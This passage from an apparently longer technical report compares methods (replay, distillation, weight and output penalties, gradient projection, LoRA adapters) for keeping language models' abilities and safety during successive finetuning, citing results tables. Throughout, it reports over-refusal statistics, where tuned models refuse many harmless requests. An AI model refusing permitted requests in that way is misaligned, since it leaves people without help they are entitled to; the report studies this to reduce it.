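The researchers measured over-refusal in the models trained on poisoned data, using three sets of harmless requests that look harmful. After ordinary finetuning, the models refused about 1% of these requests. With DER they refused 14.4% after training on maths, 8.9% after film reviews and 16.1% after code. With LwF they refused between 1.4% and 3.0%. The paper doesn't give the rate for the safe model before task training, so DER may have preserved over-refusal that the safe model already had.

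Cutting the buffer had little effect on safety. With the poisoned maths data, DER's attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. The maths scores, in the same order, were 20.8, 20.4 and 21.8. Fifty examples are 1% of the task data, the same proportion that *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019) found sufficient for a model learning a series of text classification and question-answering tasks. The researchers didn't report over-refusal for the smaller buffers, so it's unclear whether they might have been preferable for reducing it.

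When the poisoned maths experiment was repeated on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, DER lowered the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma. Mistral's maths score fell by 1.6 points and Gemma's rose by 2.2.

### Refusals raise over-refusal more than distillation does

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the effects of the two replay terms, which *Unforgotten Safety* doesn't do. They used LoRA to train instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and alongside every task they used the same buffer of 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers.

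They trained with neither replay term, with each alone, and with both. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. OR-Bench-hard is a set of especially difficult harmless requests.

| | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal, XSTest | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal, XSTest | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
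| Before task training | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Task training only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Experience replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Experience replay lowered Mistral's attack success rate from a starting value of 52.1% to 1.0%, but it also raised over-refusal on the hard requests from 13.0% to 66.4%. DER left both close to their starting values, at 46.7% and 18.1%. This fits the "Sorry" example, since matching old scores restores a behaviour but doesn't strengthen it.

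The buffer also contained only harmful requests that the original model had already refused. DER could preserve those refusals, but it could do little to make Mistral refuse the harmful requests it used to answer. This explains why DER looks so much safer in *Unforgotten Safety*, where the earlier copy of the model had just been trained on 10,000 safety examples.

The benefit of staying close to the earlier model depends on how that model behaved. Llama's attack success rate was low from the start, and DER kept it low, but DER also kept Llama refusing about three quarters of the hard harmless requests. Task training alone lowered that refusal rate to 11.1% but made attacks succeed much more often.

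None of this shows up in the task scores. Mistral's final score for code similarity was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, up from 9.8 before training. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by at most 1.2 points with replay and at most 2.3 without it.

The mix of examples in the buffer also matters. For two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral with DER++ on a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Compared with the original mix of 70% harmful and 30% harmless, over-refusal on the hard requests fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. The attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second. Over-refusal was still far above the original 13.0%, so adding harmless examples helps but may not be enough. They didn't try other buffer sizes.

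Checking whether training has preserved the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests can mislead a developer who uses it in place of testing the model's answers. In Mistral, this direction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.976 after DER and 0.718 after experience replay, but experience replay gave a much lower attack success rate.

### Replaying ordinary questions during safety tuning

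Both studies protect safety while a model learns a task. The phone company needs to protect a task while its model learns safety, so refusals become the new answers and ordinary questions go into the buffer:

L = CE(refusals) + β · CE(answers to ordinary questions) + α · MSE(logits on ordinary questions, now and before)

The stored logits should come from the assistant just before stage four, and only for ordinary questions, because logits for harmful requests would preserve the answers the company wants to remove. On ordinary questions, distillation would keep the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, including its mistakes. It wouldn't need human-written answers, because the earlier assistant could supply both the answers and their logits. Neither study tested this arrangement, so the results above don't show how well it would work.

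In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues tested replay without distillation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, using supervised tuning, DPO, or one after the other. They then repeated each run with 10,000 general examples added from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions and rated answers. Replay was one of the methods they compared with gradient projection, their main interest, which the next section covers.

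The safety score in the table is the average of four tests of how well the model resists or refuses harmful requests. The ability score is the average of six tests, including factual questions, graduate-level science, general knowledge and following instructions. Higher is better for both.

| | Llama: safety | Llama: ability | Qwen: safety | Qwen: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
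| Supervised tuning | 79.8 | 47.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| Supervised tuning, general data added | 65.2 | 46.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 72.9 | 40.4 | 72.6 | 55.3 |
| DPO, general data added | 56.5 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| Supervised tuning, then DPO | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Supervised tuning, then DPO, general data added | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |

Adding general data to DPO prevented Llama's loss of ability, which was 9 points without it. In the runs that combined both kinds of tuning, general data recovered more than three quarters of Llama's loss and almost half of Qwen's.

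With supervised tuning alone, average ability was slightly lower with the general data than without it. Some abilities did come back. Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 0.8% after safety tuning but was 3.5% with the general data. Its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, stayed at 34.2% after safety tuning alone but fell to 23.6% with the general data. Qwen also got worse at following instructions. The general data, UltraFeedback, wasn't a sample of what these models had been trained on, so this was replay only in a loose sense. Qwen may have learned a new way of writing from its answers along with the old abilities, as models can from unfamiliar safety data.

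The general data erased between 45% and 85% of the safety gain in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Llama with DPO, the model ended up less safe than before safety tuning. One reason may be that the general examples were longer, so they made up about 84% of the text in supervised tuning even though the two datasets had equal numbers of examples. They also increased the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes.

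The ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues added to VLGuard greatly reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe on FigStep. But those examples came from the models' own earlier training, and FigStep is probably easier than some of Sun and colleagues' tests, which included harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's defences.

The comparison by Sun and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, the measure that ordinary examples improve most. It used only the harmful half of XSTest, where a refusal is the right response. The general data that reduced safety may also have reduced needless refusals. Sun and colleagues tried only one amount of general data, and a smaller amount might have kept more of the safety gain. The phone company should tune this amount using all three measurements.

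### Replay without the original data

Few developers publish the data behind a model's abilities or its refusals. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) notes that without the original data, replay is only approximate and less effective. An earlier copy of the model can partly make up for the missing data by generating new examples of its own behaviour. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining some of the public training data for its starting model, Nemotron 3 Super, with conversations and reasoning that the unmodified model generated. It also points out that generated examples can target whichever abilities a developer wants to keep.

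Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, used this idea to preserve safety during task training:

1. They prompt the model to write requests on safety-related topics, then have it answer them.
2. They discard requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off topic.
3. A separate guard model checks the answers, and the researchers replace unsafe ones with safe ones.
4. The result makes up 10% of the training data for the new task. Where possible, half of it consists of requests the model had originally answered unsafely.

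They trained four models on five tasks and compared these examples with two public safety datasets. For OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, the comparison could also include the original safety data. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers.

| Safety data mixed into task training | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
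| Aegis (public) | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Generated by the model | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

The generated examples worked at least as well as OLMo 2's original data. They also resembled the original answers more closely than three public datasets did, scoring 0.65 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.24 for the public datasets. The BeaverTails results show that a convenient substitute can fail badly.

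It's less clear that replay itself reduces harmful answers. When Llama 3 trained on its own answers with no filtering or correction, 5.91% of its later answers were harmful, only slightly below the 6.28% with no safety data. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered this to 4.99%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.58%. Nearly all the benefit came from refusals the model would not have given on its own. Training on corrected answers is close to ordinary safety tuning and could have the same side effects.

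Fang and colleagues' main comparison measures harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal. Accuracy mostly changed by less than a point. The exception was Mistral, which scored 73.1% on a test of pronoun meaning with safety data and 82.4% without it. It also lost 4 points on medical questions. The generated examples made up only a tenth of Mistral's training data.

Replaying more safety data could also make a model less safe. When Llama 3 was trained on maths, its rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% with a 10% share of safety data to 8.07% with a 30% share. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data added noise. There may also have been too few refusals that corrected the model's own unsafe answers, since it had originally answered fewer than 10% of the requests unsafely. A larger sample would then contain a smaller share of these corrections, which were the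 most useful examples.

The phone company could use the same approach to replace its deleted recordings. The original text model would write ordinary questions, a speech synthesizer would read them aloud, and the assistant from just before stage four would answer them. If the harmful recordings are also synthetic, this would also stop the assistant from fitting the training data by refusing every synthetic voice. But it would protect performance only on the kinds of question the text model writes, and the company would still need some real calls for testing.

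### Choosing the examples

A small buffer holds few examples, so choosing them well might help. To test this, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA-2-7B on the mixture. They sorted a pool of 2,483 safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. Refusals of harmful requests improved safety the most. Their best method uses only these refusals, in equal numbers from each category of harm.

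| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, random choice (%) | 50.7 | 38.7 | 27.4 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Attack success, chosen refusals (%) | 46.9 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

With no safety examples, the rate was about 58%. Careful choice helped most with 100 or 150 examples, where it lowered the rate by about 7 points. Simply using more examples did much more, and 250 random ones were better than 150 chosen ones. (The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. The matching result in the paper used 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

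Over-refusal rose as the number of safety examples grew, so Pham and colleagues recommend a small, well-chosen set. But choosing only refusals could make over-refusal worse. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced some of the refusals in their buffer with answers to harmless requests, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points. A company that already worries about needless refusals may therefore need different examples from the ones that best lower attack success.

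Another option is to leave out some of the new training data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do this during task training, without any safety data. For each batch, they drop examples with an unusually high or low loss. They then measure each remaining example's gradient size and train only on those closest to the median, which make up 20% of the batch.

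Three models were each trained on four tasks in a row, and the attack success rate was averaged over the four stages. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random 20% and 10.2% with the chosen 20%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of examples. Average task performance was 60.9% with the chosen 20% and 59.1% with all the data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 44.2% to 18.3%, with almost no change in task performance. The method needs about 51% more computation.

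Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients often had very short expected answers, where the model would normally write a long one. This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar wording does more damage. It also suggests that the phone company could filter its safety data the same way, by dropping the refusals that would change the assistant most.

However, the filter could easily remove refusals that the assistant still has to learn. An assistant that answers a harmful request gives the refusal a low probability, so training on that refusal produces a large gradient. Kim and colleagues' models learned preferences well without the pairs that required large changes, but Fang and colleagues got most of their improvement from the requests their model had answered unsafely. Rewriting a refusal in the assistant's own style, as Xie and colleagues did, would reduce the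 part of the gradient that comes from wording and keep the part that teaches the assistant to refuse.

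## Can limiting or redirecting weight changes prevent the loss?

Replay protects an ability by adding examples of it to the training data. A developer can instead keep the safety data unchanged and either limit the size of the weight changes or remove the part of them that harms the ability. Some of these methods need no examples of the ability during training, so a company that has deleted its recordings could still use them.

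### Penalties on the weights

Write wᵢ* for the value of weight i just before safety tuning. The simplest penalty adds the squared distance from these values to the safety loss:

L = L_safe + (λ/2) Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

A larger λ strengthens the penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, which keeps the model closer to where it started. The penalty needs no data, only a copy of the old weights, and one like it helped preserve speech chat in one of Yang and colleagues' audio models. Its weakness is that it penalizes changes to all weights equally, although some affect the model's answers far more than others.

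Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the methods compared with replay in the last section, comes from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It multiplies each squared change by that weight's own factor, Fᵢ. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and Fᵢ sets the stiffness of the spring. Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual formula, an average over examples of the ability:

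Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

p(y | x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x. Fᵢ is large if a small change in weight i would strongly affect the probability of the answers.

The squares matter because a model that has learned an ability well has an average gradient close to zero. The gradients of single examples cancel, so the first-order estimate of the damage, g_ref · d, is close to zero for any small weight change d. The damage comes from the next term. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an ideally trained model this term is ½ dᵀFd, where F is the full Fisher matrix. For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have 7 billion rows, so EWC keeps only the diagonal and ignores how changes in different weights combine.

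In the earlier example with two weights, the safety step was (−0.3, −0.4) and the ability's gradient was (−2, 1). If F came from a single example with that gradient, it would be (4, 1), and EWC's penalty for the step would be (λ/2)(4 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.16) = 0.26λ. The change in the first weight raised the ability's loss by 0.6, while the change in the second lowered it by 0.4. EWC penalizes both changes, even though the second one helped, because squaring removes the signs of the gradient and the step.

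The values of F depend on the examples used to compute them. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate in image classifiers. But even a stable estimate can miss weights that matter for topics the examples don't cover. If all 200 of the phone company's recordings are about vaccines, the weights that matter only for geography will get values near zero and can change freely. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes recomputing F from stored earlier examples. The company can't do this because it deleted its recordings, but it could have computed F before deleting them and kept only the values.

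EWC protected safety unevenly during task training in *Unforgotten Safety*, and that experiment doesn't show how well it would protect abilities during safety tuning.

### Penalties on the outputs

Two models with quite different weights can give the same answers, so another option is to penalize changes in what the model produces. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) does this on the new training data. If h(x) is the new model's last hidden state for input x, and h*(x) is the old model's, the loss is

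L = L_safe + λ · average of |h(x) − h*(x)|²

Penalizing changes to the model's hidden states works against safety tuning, because the new data are harmful requests and the old model's hidden states on those requests led to harmful answers.

A KL penalty has the same problem. Reinforcement learning often includes one to keep a model's probabilities π close to those of an earlier copy, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

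The sum runs over possible responses y. Suppose the assistant can only refuse or answer, and safety tuning raises its probability of refusing a harmful request from 10% to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9) = 1.76, so training penalizes the model for the change the company wanted.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained models with and without this KL penalty using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Without the penalty, the models became much safer but lost a lot of general ability. Adding it preserved more of that ability but left the models much less safe than those trained without it.

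As with distillation, computing the penalty only on ordinary questions avoids the conflict, but it directly protects only the kinds of question in the sample.

### Smaller steps

Lowering the learning rate is easier than any of these penalties. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that many reports of severe forgetting after supervised finetuning result from choosing the settings that score best on the new task. They compared settings that did about equally well on that task. Both the learning rate and the batch size differ within each pair below, and changes are in points.

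| New task and model | Learning rate, batch size | Gain on new task | Change in earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| General knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| General knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Following instructions, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
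| Following instructions, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |

Two of the five earlier abilities tested in Llama involved resisting harmful requests, so part of its loss is a decline in safety. The tool-use figures for Qwen cover only abilities other than safety.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that stopping training sooner would not have prevented the severe forgetting, because it began early. Smaller batches meant more updates for the same data but apparently did not cause more forgetting. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with preference data, by contrast, training on a random twentieth of the pairs, with a twentieth of the updates, greatly reduced one model's loss of ability.

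Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that wouldn't require testing earlier abilities. They used several measures of how far the weights had moved, but none noticeably distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. This is a reason to doubt the plain squared-distance penalty, which limits how far the weights move, regardless of direction.

A lower learning rate didn't work for every task. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 on old abilities. With settings that kept the loss under 2 points, the model gained only 7.3. Self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own attempts with guidance from a copy that can see the right answer, did better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4. This fits the evidence that rewriting safety data in the model's own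 words reduces the damage.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a vision model. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ reduced the loss on unfamiliar pictures and questions from 33.6 points to 1.5, even over about 80,000 updates, and lowered the score on the new task by only 0.2 points. But the model that kept choosing the object's name, whatever the question, was trained at this lower rate. Mixing in more varied instructions did help with that habit. A lower learning rate may not stop refusal from spreading either.

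None of these new tasks was safety tuning, and the evidence that low learning rates help there is weaker. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate as the worst runs in the table, so a lower rate might have avoided some of its 31-point loss. But in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues report a rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tried, and Qwen2.5-7B still lost 7 points on following instructions after only about 234 updates of supervised tuning.

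A developer can lower the learning rate without any earlier data, but needs tests to choose the rate. Joshi and colleagues arrived at the same settings with three tests (general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful prompts) as with their full set of nine. The choice of tests matters because, at the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks with free-form answers but by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. For safety tuning, a developer would also have to test whether the model refuses harmless requests.

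### Removing the part of a step that does harm

Gradient projection keeps the step at nearly full size but changes its direction. It uses the step d closest to the original safety step that satisfies g_ref · d = 0, so the ability's loss stays constant to first order.

To find it, split the safety gradient into a multiple of g_ref and a remainder g′ perpendicular to g_ref:

g_safe = c g_ref + g′

Taking the dot product of both sides with g_ref removes g′ and gives c = (g_safe · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref). The projected gradient is therefore

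g′ = g_safe − [(g_safe · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

In the example, g_safe = (3, 4) and g_ref = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −2, and g_ref · g_ref is 5, so c = −0.4. Subtracting −0.4 × (−2, 1) turns (3, 4) into (2.2, 4.4).

With a step size of 0.1, the weights now change by (−0.22, −0.44). The ability's loss changes by (−2) × (−0.22) + 1 × (−0.44) = 0, whereas the original step raised it by 0.2. The safety loss changes by 3 × (−0.22) + 4 × (−0.44) = −2.42, compared with −2.5 for the original step, so protecting the ability reduces the progress on safety by about 3%.

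Projection keeps a share 1 − cos² of the safety progress, where cos is the cosine similarity between the safety gradient and the ability gradient. If the gradients are perpendicular, projection loses none of this progress. If they point in exactly opposite directions, no useful step remains, because every small step that improves safety also harms the ability.

To protect several abilities, a developer computes a gradient for each, converts these gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, and removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along each vector. A model with billions of weights has billions of independent directions in which they can change, so protecting two usually leaves plenty for safety training to use.

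### Projection during safety tuning

Sun and colleagues treat safety tuning as continual learning and use this method to protect general abilities. They took 200 examples of helpful answers from UltraFeedback and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval. During training, they computed one gradient from each set and removed both directions from each safety gradient. They recomputed these directions every 30 updates in supervised tuning and every 5 in DPO.

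The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B after supervised tuning, and higher is better on every test. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's defences. WildChat measures refusal of toxic requests from real conversations.

| | Before tuning | Plain tuning | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 |
| WildChat | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 |
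| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 |
| AdvGLUE (misleadingly altered text) | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 |

Projection restored the SimpleQA score and most of the IFEval score but hardly improved AdvGLUE. It also lowered StrongReject by 3 points and WildChat by almost 7. When the 10,000 general examples were used instead of projection, StrongReject was only 70.38 and IFEval was 53.42.

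In both models and with all three kinds of tuning, projection recovered between about half and nearly all of the ability lost on the six-test average, while average safety was at most 2.3 points lower than with plain tuning. The largest recovery was in Llama after DPO, where the IFEval score was 67.28 before tuning, 41.22 with plain tuning and 63.77 with projection. But the StrongReject score fell from 97.66 with plain DPO to 85.89 with projection.

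Supervised tuning with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, about 60% longer than plain tuning, even though projection needed few extra examples. It was still over an hour faster than tuning with the general data.

Sun and colleagues summarize each model with an "average gain", which rose from 33.91% to 39.06% when they added projection to Qwen's supervised tuning. This figure is the average percentage change from the starting score over ten tests, so changes on tests with low starting scores count most. Plain tuning raised the WildChat score from 16 to 64.2, a gain of 301% that contributes 30 of its 33.91 points. SimpleQA started at 3.33, so projection's lead of under 3 points over plain tuning counts as 85 percentage points. Without SimpleQA, plain tuning would have the higher average gain, at 46% compared with 42%. The individual scores are better evidence that projection works than this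 average.

Those scores have no error bars, and the main results seem to combine figures from runs with 150 and 200 reference examples. One helpfulness score for the projected Qwen model is 89.97 in the main results and 87.07 elsewhere. None of these tests measures over-refusal either.

### Which reference examples matter?

Sun and colleagues varied the reference examples in Qwen's supervised tuning.

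| Reference examples | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain tuning) | 90.48 | 0.79 | 57.30 |
| Helpful and truthful answers, 200 of each | 87.43 | 3.61 | 63.03 |
| Helpful and truthful answers, 100 of each | 85.61 | 3.54 | 63.22 |
| Helpful and truthful answers, 50 of each | 86.87 | 3.35 | 61.74 |
| Helpful and truthful answers, no refresh | 89.04 | 1.02 | 58.04 |
| Helpful answers only | 91.60 | 1.16 | 58.04 |
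| Truthful answers only | 86.09 | 3.70 | 62.85 |
| School maths only, 200 examples | 91.23 | 3.44 | 60.63 |

Using 100 to 200 examples for each protected ability worked about equally well, and even 50 gave most of the benefit. The phone company could record that many questions in a day or two.

The choice of examples mattered more than the number. In principle, projection protects only the abilities that the reference gradients represent, and the poor result on AdvGLUE fits this. Other results are hard to explain this way. Helpful answers did little to preserve instruction following, while truthful answers preserved most of it, and school maths problems restored factual recall almost completely.

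One possible explanation is that plain tuning taught the model to decline short factual questions. Any reference example with a direct answer would then oppose that change, whatever its subject. Long, helpful replies might oppose it less, because their opening words contribute little to the average gradient. This is a guess, since Sun and colleagues don't report how often the model declined to answer, but it would be easy to check.

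For the phone assistant, the safest reference questions would be spoken ones on varied subjects, with short, direct answers. The questions would be passed through the assistant's own speech encoder. These projection experiments all used text, so the company couldn't assume that written reference questions would protect the assistant's ability to answer spoken ones.

### Why the protection doesn't last

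The equation g_ref · d = 0 holds only at the weights where the developer computed g_ref. Suppose that after some training the ability's gradient in the two-weight model changes from (−2, 1) to (−2, 0.5). The same projected step, (−0.22, −0.44), would raise the ability's loss by 0.22, so the developer has to recompute the gradient and find a new direction.

When Sun and colleagues computed the reference directions only once, at the start, the model did almost as badly as with plain tuning (see the row without a refresh in the table above). With DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.50 without a refresh, 2.91 with a refresh every 10 updates and 3.35 with one every 5. A model that already has an ability may have only a small, noisy gradient for it at the start, so the initial direction may not predict later damage well.

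Springer and colleagues explain mathematically how training can harm a behaviour that it seems to leave alone at first. If g is the gradient of the new training loss and H is the matrix of its rates of change, the weights after a short time t have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g

Even if the first term is perpendicular to every direction that matters for the old behaviour, the second term, which comes from the curvature of the loss, can still push the weights into those directions. This movement grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of the movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16, although this holds only early in training.

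The paper is about task training that erodes safety, but the same argument could apply to safety training that erodes other abilities. Springer and colleagues describe the effect as inevitable under certain conditions, including enough curvature toward the sensitive directions. Their experiments measured how strongly different datasets changed the weights that matter for safety, which mostly predicted harm after full finetuning but not after LoRA. They didn't measure the curvature or test whether projection fails. The argument supports frequent refreshes, but it doesn't show that projection can't work.

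### Protecting a layer's outputs

Niu and colleagues' projection method doesn't need repeated refreshes. They run 1,000 ordinary examples of common sense, maths and code through the model before safety training and save the inputs to each weight matrix. If the columns of K are those inputs and D is the change to matrix W, then DK = 0 implies

(W + D)K = WK + DK = WK

If multiplying the weight change D by each saved input gives zero, the layer's output for those inputs stays exactly the same, however large D is. To get such a change, researchers find the directions in which the saved inputs have almost no component and keep only the part of each safety gradient that acts on those directions. The protection is approximate because in practice those components are not exactly zero, and an ordinary question unlike the 1,000 examples may still get a different answer.

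They applied this projection to reinforcement learning without the KL penalty. Llama-3-8B's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a varied set of unsafe requests, fell from 34.15% to 16.81%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 41.88% to 19.54%. Both models' scores on school maths rose slightly, but Llama lost almost 3 points on a test of general instructions. After DPO on the same dataset's safety labels, Llama's maths score fell from 75.44% to 62.55%, though the projection was not the only difference between the runs. None of the tests measured over-refusal.

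Protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change to learn safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the reference sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved but safety got worse. Collecting as many reference examples as possible can therefore make safety training less effective.

### Making an ability robust in advance

A developer could also try to make the ability harder to damage before safety tuning begins. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, do this with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward of the current model π. Theirs considers every model Q within a certain KL divergence of π and maximizes the average reward of the worst one. This sounds impossible to compute, but for a suitable constant λ it reduces to maximizing

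−λ log(average of e^(−r/λ))

where r is the reward for each response the current model gives. The formula puts extra weight on low rewards. Suppose one model always earns 0.8, and another earns 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half. Both average 0.8, but with λ = 0.2 the second scores only 0.71. Training therefore favors consistently good answers, and a small later change to the model has fewer bad answers to make more common. The full objective also includes a KL penalty that keeps π near its own starting point.

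Most of the experiments protect safety during later task training, but one protects maths ability. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with either GRPO or their robust method, and both versions scored 73.0% on MATH500. After LoRA finetuning on code, the GRPO version's maths score fell to 42.3%, while the robust version's fell only to 64.5%. The two versions' coding scores were almost the same, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

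The result depends on λ. The 64.5% came from λ = 2, the best of seven values tested, and λ = 10 gave only 44.5%. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that the spread of rewards during training predicted the best value, so a developer may not need to test every value.

Training on refusals could still do different damage from training on code, which this experiment doesn't test. The method also has to be applied before safety tuning, and it needs a reward that measures the ability. The phone company would have to repeat the second stage with reinforcement learning and a way to score spoken answers, which would make more sense for its next assistant than for the one it has already finished.

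## Does a separate LoRA adapter keep safety from interfering?

The phone company can't easily repeat its second stage, but it can put the safety training into a LoRA adapter of its own. It would freeze the finished assistant and train only the two thin matrices B and A. A layer with weights W then computes

h = Wx + g BAx

where g sets the adapter's strength (and B includes the usual scaling constant). Setting g to 0 gives back the stage-three assistant exactly, and values between 0 and 1 weaken the safety change without further training.

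The old weights stay frozen, but the adapter still acts on every question. At rank 1, B is a single column b, A is a single row a, and the adapter adds b multiplied by a · x, where x is the layer's input. Suppose a = (0, 0, 1), and x is (1, 2, 3) for a harmful request and (2, 1, 0.1) for an ordinary question. The adapter then adds 3b for the harmful request and 0.1b for the ordinary question. It would add nothing for the ordinary question only if x were perpendicular to a, and ordinary LoRA training doesn't enforce that.

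If the company also used LoRA to teach the assistant its job, the two adapters add up:

h = W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

A safety adapter and a task adapter can interfere even when they sit in different layers, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all later ones. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) combines several task adapters for each input, and about 16% of the combined pairs pushed the model's activations in partly opposing directions. However, that method picks adapters for their relevance to the input, while an always-on safety adapter is applied regardless of relevance.

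### An adapter that is always on

*CLEAR* (2026) compares an ordinary safety adapter with a gated one. The gate is a small network that uses the frozen model's hidden states for a prompt to set the adapter's strength, g, for the whole answer. All three kinds of training below used the same harmful and harmless prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | School maths (GSM8K) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
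|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 32.25 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Full finetuning | 2.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| LoRA, always on | 0.00 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| LoRA with a gate | 0.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

Freezing the old weights saved almost none of the maths score, while the gate saved most of it. But the gated model had the lowest MMLU score of the four, and on the smaller Gemma-2-2B the gate raised over-refusal from 4.8% to 9.6%. With the adapter always on, over-refusal was 4.4%.

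*SafeRI* (2026) makes the choice at each word, in a model that accepts images as input. While its detector is inactive, the next-word probabilities are exactly those of the frozen model. This comes closest to real isolation, but only while the detector correctly identifies what is harmless.

### Evidence that LoRA avoids the safety tax

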